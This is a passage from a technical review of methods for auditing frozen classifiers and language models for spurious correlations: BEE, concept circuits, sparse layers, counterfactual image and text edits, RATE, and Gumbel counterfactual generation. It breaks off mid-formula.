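Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, for general bird features, the shape of the feet, and water in the background. The name "waterbird" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "landbird" has (0.8, −0.6, 0). Training on photographs that mostly show waterbirds over water might move the weights to (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and (0.6, −0.48, −0.64). If "lake" is (0, 0, 1) and "nest" is (1, 0, 0), the scores for the waterbird class are:

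| Concept | Similarity to waterbird weights | Similarity to landbird weights | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lake | 0.64 | −0.64 | 0 | 1.28 |
| nest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The waterbird weights are about equally similar to both concepts, but "nest" is just as similar to the landbird weights, so it can't influence the choice between the classes.

To decide how many concepts to keep, BEE sorts the scores, smooths them and draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest. It cuts the list where the scores fall furthest below the line.

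With a thousand classes, the minimum is the similarity to the least related class, so one concept can score high for several related classes. bit-ml's *BEE Aware of Spuriousness*, a summary by the same research group, instead subtracts the highest similarity to any other class, which is stricter. With two classes, the two formulas give the same result whenever the score is positive.

Păduraru and colleagues emphasise how the weights drift, but their score uses only the final weights. A concept that CLIP already places near the class name could therefore score high without any training. They think the correlations they found come mostly from the datasets rather than from CLIP, but acknowledge that they can't formally separate the two. Comparing each score with its value before training would help to separate them.

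### Tests on known correlations

On Waterbirds, BEE started from 294 candidate concepts and recovered the planted backgrounds. The highest-scoring concepts were "swimming in the water" for waterbirds (0.115) and "forest floor" for landbirds (0.056). On CelebA, it flagged "man" and "hat" for non-blond hair and nothing for blond hair.

Păduraru and colleagues also checked the concepts by adding them to captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the caption whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. With plain captions such as "a photo of a waterbird", its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.2%. Accuracy rose to 50.3% when the captions for each class included the flagged concepts from both classes, so that waterbirds appeared in forests as well as lakes. It fell to 16.7% when each class received only its own concepts, because the captions then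 repeated the spurious correlation. The concepts BEE found evidently affect CLIP's choices, though this test uses CLIP's captions rather than the trained weights.

The researchers also applied BEE to hospital notes on chest X-rays, using a classifier built on mGTE, a text embedding model. BEE flagged "chest examination" as a sign of the label "no finding". When this phrase was added to every note, the classifier's accuracy rose by 2.1% on "no finding" notes and fell by 2.2% on the others. The classifier therefore relied on the phrase, but only slightly on average.

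### Firefighters without a fire truck

On ImageNet, with its thousand classes, the top concepts for "fire truck" were "firefighter spraying", "group of firefighters" and "firefighters". ImageNet has no class for firefighters. To test whether firefighters alone would produce the answer "fire truck", Păduraru and colleagues had an image generator draw a peafowl, which does have a class, with and without firemen. They made 1,000 images for each description and checked them by hand. They did the same for two other flagged concepts:

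| Generated images | Classified correctly | Classified as the suggested class |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100% | 0% fire truck |
| Peafowl with firemen | 5.3% | 93.4% fire truck |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | 0% crossword |
| Mexican hairless dog with a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | 36.6% crossword |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | 0% American lobster |
| Bernese mountain dog with shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | 37.2% American lobster |

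The classifier was a linear layer on a frozen CLIP model, ViT-L/14. The fall in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, since adding people or food makes any picture harder to classify. The last column is more specific evidence, and it is very convincing for the firemen. It is less convincing for the lobster, because more than half of the wrong answers were neither the dog nor the lobster. Adding something similar that BEE had not flagged, such as police officers, would be a useful control.

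With a different image generator and only 20 images of each kind, accuracy on the peafowl fell from 100% to 50%, and every wrong answer was "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues report the same pattern in news photographs but don't say how many.

### Correlations without counterexamples

Suppose every photograph of a firefighter in a dataset also shows a fire truck. A classifier that relies on firefighters to recognize fire trucks will make no mistakes as a result, either on the training images or on test images from the same source. The method of Vitry and colleagues starts from a model's mistakes, so it would not detect this reliance.

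The weights still change. For an image with embedding z, ordinary training changes the weights for class k in proportion to

(1 − p_k) × z if the image belongs to the class, and −p_k × z if it doesn't,

where p_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k. Each photograph of a fire truck therefore adds a multiple of its whole embedding to the weights, including the part that represents the firefighters. The dataset never shows a firefighter alone, but the phrase "firefighter" has an embedding of its own, so the auditor can measure its similarity to the weights. In effect, the phrase replaces the missing photograph.

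Counting how often firefighters appear with fire trucks would also reveal the correlation in the data, but not whether a classifier had learned it.

To test BEE in this situation, Păduraru and colleagues removed the training examples in groups that break the correlation. They then retrained the linear classifier with a penalty that pushed all classes' similarities to each flagged concept towards the same value. In the example above, the similarities of 0.64 and −0.64 to "lake" would both move towards 0.

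| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Penalty on random concepts | Penalty on BEE's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.2% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| CelebA | 9.6% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CivilComments (offensive online comments) | 18.6% | 19.1% | 31.3% |

The random concepts had passed the same filter, so BEE's selection was evidently better than chance on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The gain on CelebA was negligible, although BEE flagged "man" among other concepts.

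BEE shows that the weights respond to firefighters, but the filter's knowledge of words is what identifies the truck as the real object.

### From the linear classifier to whole networks

BEE can't be applied directly to the weights of a trained ResNet-50, because the model's internal representation has no matching text embeddings. BEE trains a new linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of the dataset and reads that classifier's weights. This takes about two minutes once the concepts are ready, but the result applies to the ResNet-50 only if both models learned the same correlations.

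Păduraru and colleagues say that the correlations persist across full fine-tuning, based on tests of dozens of other ImageNet models on the same generated images. Nearly all the models identified the peafowl perfectly when it was alone. With firemen present, accuracy was 4.6% for AlexNet, a network from 2012, 55.9% for one version of the vision transformer ViT-L/16, and 99.6% for the best versions of RegNetY. Two ResNet-50 models with different weights scored 30.1% and 80.1%. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show how often the models chose "fire truck".

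The most direct comparison involves three vision transformers that each come in two versions. One has a linear layer on a frozen network, and the other has been fine-tuned throughout:

| Model | Peafowl with firemen, linear layer | Peafowl with firemen, fully fine-tuned | Bernese with shrimp, linear layer | Bernese with shrimp, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.2% | 88.9% | 84.6% | 59.1% |
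| ViT-L/16 | 97.4% | 92.1% | 72.5% | 93.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | 99.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 86.4% |

Full fine-tuning made the added object less harmful in two of the six comparisons and more harmful in the other four, though one of those four differences was only 0.3 points. The fully fine-tuned versions also take larger images, which may account for some of the differences. Still, these results give no reason to expect a linear classifier to predict how strongly a whole network relies on a concept.

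*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which set pairs of text features against each other in Qwen3-1.7B, supports this caution. Short inserted strings influenced fine-tuned models far more than their small effect on the average representation would suggest. Naming the intended feature in the instructions usually moved a fine-tuned model towards that feature but barely moved a probe. An auditor should therefore treat BEE's list as suspicions to test on the actual model.

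### Concept circuits in vision transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to read more than the last layer. Besides its attention heads, a vision transformer contains small networks called MLPs, which process each patch separately. The researchers trained a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs of a frozen transformer. At each layer, an encoder turns the MLP's input into 6,144 features, nearly all of which are zero for any one patch. Decoders then use the features from that layer and earlier ones to predict the MLP's output. A person works out what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most.

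The connection from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

w(s→t) = D_s · E_t,

where D_s is the sum of everything that feature s adds to the layers in between, and E_t is the pattern that activates feature t. This weight is the same for every image. However, two features may have a large weight by accident and almost never be active together, so Chen and colleagues multiply it by how often they are:

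adjusted weight = P(s and t both active) × w(s→t).

For example, a weight of 2 becomes 0.02 if the two features are active together 1% of the time, and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.10 if they are active together 20% of the time. The resulting network of features and connections is the model's global concept circuit.

To check that the connections matter, the researchers took 50 ImageNet classes, set the ten most strongly connected concepts for each class to their average values, and measured accuracy on the class:

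| Model | Original accuracy | Random concepts | Highest unadjusted weights | Highest adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| ViT trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

This is good evidence that the adjusted weights identify concepts the models use, especially for CLIP. It doesn't test whether any of the concepts are spurious.

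To find spurious concepts, Chen and colleagues choose the feature with the most influence on a class's logit and look at the features that feed into it. They flag input features that have a high global weight but are rarely active together with the chosen feature in images of the class. The images come from three datasets to reduce the bias of any single dataset. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the method flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Earlier work had found the same two correlations, which is encouraging, but the researchers show only these two classes.

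A large weight between features that are rarely active together may reflect a spurious correlation or what Chen and colleagues describe as accidental interference. To find out which, an auditor would need to remove the graffiti feature or paint over the graffiti. The rule also misses spurious features that nearly always accompany the class. In the two-feature classifier, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time and has the larger weight, so it would count as a causal concept unless the auditor had images in which the correlation was weaker. Conversely, a genuine feature that few photographs show, such as a bird's open wing, could look spurious.

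For Waterbirds, the researchers instead used circuits extracted from individual images. They compared the circuits for photographs with water backgrounds to those for photographs with land backgrounds, and removed the features that appeared in only one set. With a linear classifier on CLIP ViT-B/32, accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Removing random active concepts lowered accuracy for waterbirds on land to 22%. The researchers don't report results for landbirds on water, so some of the gain could come from the classifier answering "waterbird" more often. The comparison also required the auditor to know in advance that the background was the problem.

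Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures attention only indirectly and that the global circuits don't fully describe causal relations.

### Sparse final layers and human annotators

Both methods follow earlier work that made the last layer small enough for people to inspect. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the rest of each network frozen, as in last-layer retraining, and fitted a new final layer with a penalty on its weights β:

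penalty = λ × [(1 − α)/2 × Σβ² + α × Σ|β|].

The second sum drives most weights to exactly zero. The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two sums. An ImageNet ResNet-50 normally uses 2,048 features for every class. Reducing this to 20 to 30 per class lowered accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Looking at the largest weights of the ordinary layer would not have worked as well. When the researchers kept only the ten largest weights per class, accuracy was 58.5% for the ordinary layer and 69.8% for the sparse one. The ordinary layer spreads its decision over many small weights, so the ten largest leave out much of what it does.

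Wong and colleagues then asked untrained online workers to predict the model's behaviour. Each worker saw five features that the model used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three images the model would rate highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

In another task, workers saw images from two classes that strongly activated the same feature. They described what the images had in common and said whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. The researchers counted it as spurious if it was part of the surroundings. When they added two of the patterns found this way to photographs, the sparse model changed its answers as expected, to "ballplayer" for a chain-link fence and "snorkel" for water. The original model changed its answer only in some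 cases.

The same approach exposed an unexpected bias in a text classifier. Researchers had trained Debiased-BERT not to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, identity words made up 43% of the words shown for features that indicated a non-toxic comment. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments that the sparse model had caught changed its prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The original model classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic, so it shared this weakness.

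### The vocabulary and the judgment of relevance

BEE can name only the concepts in its list, which depends on what the captioning program mentions. That program is unlikely to describe faint scanner noise or a slight blur, and Păduraru and colleagues note that such low-level features may also be lost in CLIP's embeddings. A concept circuit doesn't need a list of words in advance, but someone still has to recognise what each feature represents.

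Comparing weights for images with embeddings of text could introduce another error, because CLIP places images and text in separate regions of its space. This should have little effect on BEE's ranking. With two classes, a positive score is (w_1 − w_2)·c, so shifting every text embedding by the same amount changes every such score equally. Partly correcting for the gap slightly lowered the worst-group accuracy of the caption test on Waterbirds, from 50.3% to 48.7%. A more serious problem is that CLIP may not give a phrase and the corresponding images similar embeddings, which would make the score unreliable even if the classifier depends on what the phrase describes.

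The filter that decides which concepts belong to a class can also make mistakes. It uses WordNet to remove words above or below the class in the hierarchy, but not neighbours. BEE's top concepts for "bald eagle" include "osprey", and those for "coffeemaker" include "kettle". A model that confuses a kettle with a coffeemaker is mixing up similar-looking objects, which isn't evidence that it relies on the surroundings. "Row of american flags", another top concept for "bald eagle", is a much better candidate for a spurious correlation. For offensive comments, BEE flagged "hate" and "troll", although adding either word can make a comment offensive.

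Human annotators can avoid some of these mistakes, but their judgments also depend on the instructions they receive. Wong and colleagues' distinction between an object and its surroundings works for fences behind ballplayers, but it would fail for the training set of bright dogs and dark cats because the spurious feature there is the animal's own colour.

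## Changing the input to test whether the model relies on a feature

The generated peafowl with and without firemen were separate pictures, so they could differ in other ways. A stricter test changes only one feature of an input and compares the frozen model's outputs for the two versions. Flipping the background in the two-feature classifier's input was a test of this type.

A change in the output points to a spurious correlation only if the right answer stays the same. For example, if a forest replaces the water behind a waterbird, the right answer is still "waterbird". If the model samples its text, the auditor must also keep the random draws fixed, because otherwise the two outputs could differ by chance.

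The hard part is changing the feature without changing the rest of the input. A photograph's background can't simply be turned off, and removing "never" from a sentence usually means rewriting some of the words around it.

### Steering an image with gradients

If an auditor follows the input gradient and changes the pixels until the classifier gives a different answer, a person may see no difference, because tiny changes to many pixels are often enough. An autoencoder makes the change visible. Its encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers z, and its decoder D turns z back into an image. The auditor changes z instead of the pixels, and the new image tends to look like a real picture because D generates it.

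Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, use a version of this called Latent Shift. If f is the classifier's output, a probability between 0 and 1, the new list is

z_λ = z − λ × ∂f(D(z))/∂z,

where λ is the step size. A program adjusts λ until the probability has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The researchers chose 0.6 because an image that only just crosses the decision boundary often looks too much like the original. The auditor needs the classifier's gradients but not its training data, and can use one autoencoder for many classifiers.

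Suppose z consists of the two features in the two-feature classifier, and both are +1, so the logit is 4.33. Following the gradient until the logit reaches 0 moves the background from 1 to −0.20 and the core feature from 1 to 0.43. The background moves further because it has the larger weight, but both features change.

Someone then has to look at the new image and decide what changed. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz et al., 2026) distinguishes true counterfactuals from false ones. For example, a classifier for blond hair may have learned to use gender. If the original photograph shows a blond woman, a new image of the same woman with dark hair is a true counterfactual, because a causal feature has changed and so has the right answer. A new image of a blond man that the classifier no longer labels "blond" is a false counterfactual,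 because only the confounded feature has changed. Despite the name, false counterfactuals are what an auditor hopes to find, because each one shows the classifier changing its answer when the right answer stayed the same.

Bender and colleagues repair classifiers by adding false counterfactuals to the training data with the original label, then fine-tuning on the result. An auditor of a frozen model can stop before this repair. An image in which the woman has become a dark-haired man is of little use for repair or auditing, since it doesn't show which change mattered. Following the gradient easily produces such combined changes, as it did with the two features.

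### Feeding one classifier's counterfactuals to others

Nobody can inspect thousands of counterfactuals by eye. Cohen and colleagues automate part of the work with counterfactual alignment. They make a counterfactual for one classifier, the base classifier f_b, and show it to another classifier f_1 that recognises something else. Then they calculate

relative change = (change in f_1) / (change in f_b).

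Suppose a counterfactual lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.90 to 0.30 and the probability of "water background" from 0.80 to 0.59. The relative change is −0.21/−0.60 = 0.35, which suggests that removing the evidence for a waterbird also removed some of the water. A value near 0 means the second classifier's output hardly changed, and a negative value means the two outputs moved in opposite directions.

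The researchers applied this to 40 classifiers of facial attributes trained on CelebA, averaging the results for each across 400 images. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but their alignment was low. Two classifiers can therefore make matching predictions on many photographs without using the same features. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were weakly correlated in the labels but had high alignment. The "smiling" output fell with the "pointy nose" output in one of two example images but not in the other, so an average can hide a correlation that matters only for some faces.

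To check the method, Cohen and colleagues built a classifier with a known bias by adding two outputs together:

biased output = smiling + 0.3 × arched eyebrows.

For one example image, the relative change of "arched eyebrows" was 0.01 with the original smile classifier as the base and 0.97 with the biased one. The method clearly detected the planted bias, but this was an easy test because the eyebrow classifier used to detect the bias was also part of the biased classifier. A real spurious correlation enters through training.

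The result also shows why relative change doesn't measure how much a classifier relies on a feature. Eyebrows have a weight of 0.3, so they accounted for only 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall in the biased output, while the smile accounted for most of it.

A better test uses three models trained on Waterbirds. One was trained in the ordinary way, one with GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, and one with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a second time with more weight on the examples the model first got wrong. The last column gives the AUC on photographs chosen to break the link between bird and background. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random waterbird above a random landbird.

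| Training | Relative change, water classifier | Relative change, land classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| GroupDRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| JTT | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

The models with higher alignment did worse on the difficult photographs, as expected if alignment reflects reliance on the background, but this comparison covers only three models. The paper's abstract also lists JTT among the methods that reduced spurious correlations, but here JTT increased the alignment.

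The numbers are much smaller on CelebA. In one experiment, the alignment between "blond hair" and "male" was −0.081 for an ordinary classifier, which had an AUC of only 0.77 on photographs that broke the correlation. Training designed to remove the correlation brought the alignment to −0.039 and raised the AUC to 0.93. An auditor with only the first classifier would probably have dismissed −0.081 as negligible, so relative change is more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model.

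The second classifier may also be flawed. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both respond to beaches. Their outputs would change together even though neither counterfactual involved cows or chickens. A "beach" classifier that responds to cows instead would fail to reveal a cow classifier's reliance on beaches. The researchers suggest using several classifiers for the same attribute, trained on different data.

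A counterfactual also can't reveal a feature that the autoencoder's decoder can't redraw. For Waterbirds, the researchers used an autoencoder trained on a broad collection of photographs, and it had difficulty changing features of the birds.

### Editing one direction at a time

A disentangled diffusion autoencoder (DiDAE) avoids mixing features by moving the representation along one direction at a time. It has four steps:

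1. A frozen encoder, such as CLIP, turns the image into a representation z.
2. A dictionary of directions breaks z down into components. Ideally each component stands for one concept, such as hair colour.
3. The program moves one component k to the end of the range it takes in real images. The new representation is z′ = z + (c′ − c)v, where v is the direction and c and c′ are the old and new values of the component.
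4. A diffusion decoder, which produces images by removing noise in stages, draws z′. It starts from noise that would have reproduced the original image, so that pose and layout stay roughly the same.

None of these steps needs a gradient. To test a particular classifier, the auditor fits a linear probe P(z) = w·z + b that imitates it. The probe determines which end of the range to move towards. It also predicts the distance at which the classifier should change its answer:

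δ* = −P(z)/(w·v).

In the two-feature classifier with both features at +1, the core feature would have to move by −4.33/1.39 = −3.12 to reverse the answer on its own, but it can only move by −2. The background would have to move by −1.47, which is within its range. Editing the features separately therefore shows that only the background can reverse the answer by itself, which was unclear when the gradient changed both.

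The dictionary can come from labelled examples of each concept or from an unsupervised method. Both worked about equally well on Square, a synthetic dataset that pairs the brightness of a square with the brightness of its background. But the directions an unsupervised method finds may not match anything a person can name.

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with several other methods. The table shows two that use gradients, SCE and FastDiME. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images in which the researchers made the presence of a tumour correlate with the hospital.

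| Dataset | Method | Flip rate | Gain | Counterfactuals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | DiDAE | 81.9% | 77.0% | 47.8 |
| Square | SCE | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.02 |
| Square | FastDiME | 6.9% | 66.3% | 2.4 |
| CelebA | DiDAE | 58.9% | 35.5% | 14.3 |
| CelebA | SCE | 96.5% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| CelebA | FastDiME | 8.4% | 13.1% | 1.5 |
| Camelyon17 | DiDAE | 58.3% | 35.0% | 0.35 |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 43.0% | 22.2% | 0.02 |
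| Camelyon17 | FastDiME | 34.6% | 15.3% | 0.43 |

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), an earlier version of the work, defines these measures. The flip rate counts an edit only if it changes the answer of both the classifier and a second network trained to imitate it, which excludes noise that works only on the classifier's exact weights. Gain is the share of the gap between group-averaged accuracy and 100% that fine-tuning on the false counterfactuals closes. For example, a rise from 60% to 80% is a Gain of 50%.

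DiDAE is about 2,400 times as fast as SCE on Square, but on Camelyon17 it is only 17 times as fast as SCE and slightly slower than FastDiME. These speeds don't include the time needed to train the decoder and the dictionary. Square also suits DiDAE well because the researchers trained its encoder on the factors that generate the pictures.

Neither method gave better quality on every dataset. SCE was better on Square. On CelebA, it changed the classifier's answer far more often, but many of its images had masks or unnatural textures over the face, and its Gain was lower. I would give more weight to Gain than to the flip rate here, since fine-tuning on meaningless textures shouldn't teach a classifier to ignore gender. However, the SCE results on CelebA and Camelyon17 come from single runs.

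Bender and colleagues also use DiDAE to search for shortcuts that nobody has named. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 directions and a linear classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars using features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image model. A direction scores a point each time the redrawn image changes the real classifier's prediction and re-encoding the image confirms that the intended component moved the right way. The top direction changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The next directions changed railway tracks and graffiti. The tracks were a new finding, but Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported graffiti as a spurious feature for freight cars in 2023, which supports the ranking.

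The researchers also planted a shortcut by filtering the training images so that a jet of water predicted "fireboat". The water jet ranked first. The linear probe predicted 444 changed answers for it, of which 109 occurred in the real classifier and 92 passed the second check. The probe alone would have ranked a direction labelled "hertfordshire" second, with 309 predicted changes, but only 4 of those passed.

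These checks confirm that the intended component changed, but not that everything else stayed the same. Many of the railway edits redrew the whole scene, and some left a track with no car on it, which the classifier labeled a freight car. The tracks may well matter, but such an image doesn't isolate their effect. The practical harm was also small, since the classifier got only two of the 45 test photographs with tracks wrong.

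### Text patterns as executable rules

With text, the auditor can define a suspected feature exactly. UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's method, expresses each feature as a line of code that returns true or false. One such rule checks whether the second sentence of a pair contains "no", "not", "never" or a similar word. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels, proposes features and writes the rules. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description.

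For MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty rules left 172. The researchers kept the ten with the best combined score for how strongly, reliably and often they predicted a label. Each association also had to hold in a separate part of the data.

Before editing anything, UNMASK screens each pattern on examples where the pattern is present but the right label contradicts it. Suppose 200 sentence pairs contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and the model calls 60 of them contradictions. Among 200 control pairs without a negation word, it does so for 30. The two rates are 0.30 and 0.15, and the overall rate is 0.225, so

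z = (0.30 − 0.15)/√(0.225 × 0.775 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 3.6.

The screen requires a one-sided p-value below 0.01, which corresponds to a z of about 2.33, so this pattern passes.

The screen does not flag a version of the two-feature classifier that uses only the core feature, whereas a simple count of agreements would. Among examples with label −1, that classifier predicts +1 for 20% of them whether the background is +1 or −1, so z would be close to 0. The classifier that follows the background would predict +1 for 100% of these examples when the background is +1 and 0% when it is −1.

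This works because the two features are independent given the label. In real sentences, features may not be independent in this way, and pairs that contain "never" without being contradictions may be harder for other reasons. All ten MNLI patterns passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the screen did not narrow the list.

### Verified edits and their results

GPT-4o writes the edits that remove each pattern. The rule checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks whether the label still applies. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

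The table shows six of the ten MNLI patterns, with the average change for BERT:

| Pattern | Associated label | Edited pairs | Change in probability (points) | Confirmed for BERT | Confirmed for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words overlap | entailment | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neutral | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
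| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| Opposite absolute words in the two sentences | contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

The last pattern is the only one that neither model appeared to rely on. But its average effect on BERT was nearly as large as that of negation words, which passed the test with 421 pairs. With only 27 pairs for the last pattern, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The result is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that BERT ignores the pattern.

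On toxic comments, all ten patterns passed for both models, with falls of 24 to 67 points. When a comment contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone. For example, part of the 43-point fall for religious words may come from insults removed in the same edit. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still passed for BERT.

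In film reviews, by contrast, the leading patterns were words like "superb" and "terrible". None of the 13 that the researchers could test was confirmed, and the average changes were below one point. This fits the causal definition, under which such words are not spurious in a review. BERT may still use them, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, which could remain clear from the new wording or the rest of the review.

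A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the right label, including 45 of the 50 for MNLI. In a typical failure, "never" became "rarely", which made a contradiction less clear. If one edit in ten changes the label and the model's probability correctly falls by 50 points on those pairs, the average falls by 5 points, which is enough to pass the threshold without any spurious correlation. Such errors can't explain all the results, because RoBERTa's probabilities changed little on the same edits for three of the patterns confirmed for BERT. But the reviewer checked only five edits per pattern, which is too few to tell which results are affected.

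UNMASK also can't find a shortcut that no short rule can express, such as topic or writing style.

### When the edits bring their own correlations

Human editors cause similar problems. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers make small changes to sentence pairs so that the right label changed, hoping that models trained on both versions would learn which features determine the label. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) found that these edits strengthened two existing spurious correlations. After editing, contradictions made up an even larger share of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence, and entailments made up a larger share of the pairs with high word overlap.

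Joshi and He then trained RoBERTa separately on the edited data and on the same amount of ordinary data. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with the edited data and 63.3% with the ordinary data. On a second negation test, accuracy was 49.6% and 57.5%, respectively.

The likely cause is that workers kept making the same few kinds of edit. Adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, so the edited data links "not" more closely to contradiction. The lack of variety also teaches a model to ignore genuine evidence, such as numbers. If workers change "eating" to "drinking" but never "two" to "three", the label changes while the number stays the same. For a simple linear model, Joshi and He prove that editing only some of the genuine features can be worse than not editing at all.

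These results concern training on edited data, which an auditor of a frozen model doesn't do, but the same editing habits can make a test misleading. If every edit that creates a contradiction adds "not", a model that only reacts to "not" will appear to understand contradictions. The auditor should therefore include edits that change the label in different ways.

### Rewriting the rewrite

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to correct for unintended changes. It studies reward models, which score the responses of language models and often guide their training. To test whether a reward model favours positive sentiment, one could ask a language model to make a negative response positive and compare the scores. But GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos as it rewrites, so the difference in scores includes the effect of those corrections. Rewrites can also change too little.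 In one rewritten film review, the writer now calls the film the best but still gives it 2 instead of 1.

RATE rewrites the response a second time, back to its original sentiment, and compares the two rewritten versions. Both have corrected spelling, so its effect cancels. Suppose positive sentiment is worth 1 point to the reward model and corrected spelling 0.4:

| Original response, with typing errors | Original score | After one rewrite | After rewriting back | Effect estimated from one rewrite | Effect estimated by RATE |
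|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Positive | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With one rewrite, the estimate is too high for negative responses and too low for positive ones. These errors would cancel in an average over equal numbers of both, but not if most of the typos were in the negative responses.

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to that of the other features. If the rewriter adds exclamation marks only when it makes a response positive, the first assumption fails and RATE counts their effect as part of the effect of sentiment. The second fails if spelling affects the reward model's score only in positive responses.

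One can check whether correction is needed by rewriting a response to change its sentiment, then rewriting it again to restore the original sentiment. If the rewrites change nothing else that affects the score, the score should stay the same. In a test on responses from a collection of chatbot conversations, the scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model, clearly shifted.

UNMASK compares each original with a single rewrite by GPT-4o, so tidier wording could explain part of its results. An auditor could apply the same correction by asking GPT-4o to put the negation word back and comparing the two rewritten versions. This would remove the effect of general tidying, but not the effect of changing "never" to "rarely", since that change happens in only one direction.

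## Regenerating text under a changed condition with the same randomness

Classifiers and reward models always give the same input the same score, so if editing the input changes the score, the edit caused the change. A language model generating text usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different text.

Suppose a model can complete the sentence "He worked on the ward as a" only with "nurse", "doctor" or "teacher", whose logits are 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities are then 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Changing "He" to "She" moves the logits to 1.8, 0.3 and 0, and the probabilities to 72.0%, 16.1% and 11.9%. Two separate completions of the "He" sentence would differ 61% of the time, while a "He" completion and a separate "She" completion would differ only 56% of the time. An auditor who counted differences would therefore find fewer with the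 pronoun changed than with nothing changed.

The auditor can keep the random draws that produced the original text, change the condition and generate the text again. Making the model always take its most probable token would remove the randomness, but it would also hide the effect here, because "nurse" is the most probable token with either pronoun. Reading the probabilities is enough for a single word but not for a paragraph, because each token changes the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

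### Pearl's three levels

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, relate this to a hierarchy of causal questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- Association concerns what occurs together. How often does "nurse" follow "she" in the texts a model has written?
- Intervention concerns what happens after a deliberate change. How often does the model write "nurse" if someone puts "she" in the prompt?
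- A counterfactual concerns a particular case that has already happened. The model wrote "doctor" after "he", so what would it have written in that text if the pronoun had been "she"?

The input edits described earlier are interventions that leave any randomness free to vary. The second and third levels give the same result for a frozen classifier, whose output is not random, but different results for sampled text. Putting "she" in the prompt and sampling again also redraws the randomness, so the new text has no special connection to the old one.

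A counterfactual therefore needs a description of the model that separates the deterministic calculations from the random draws, which causal researchers call a structural equation model. Given the random draws, the equations determine everything else, so reusing the same draws under a changed condition produces exactly one new text.

### The largest logit plus noise

Ravfogel and colleagues and, independently, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, both use the Gumbel-max rule. At each step the program draws a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the largest total:

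token = the v with the largest ℓ_v + g_v,

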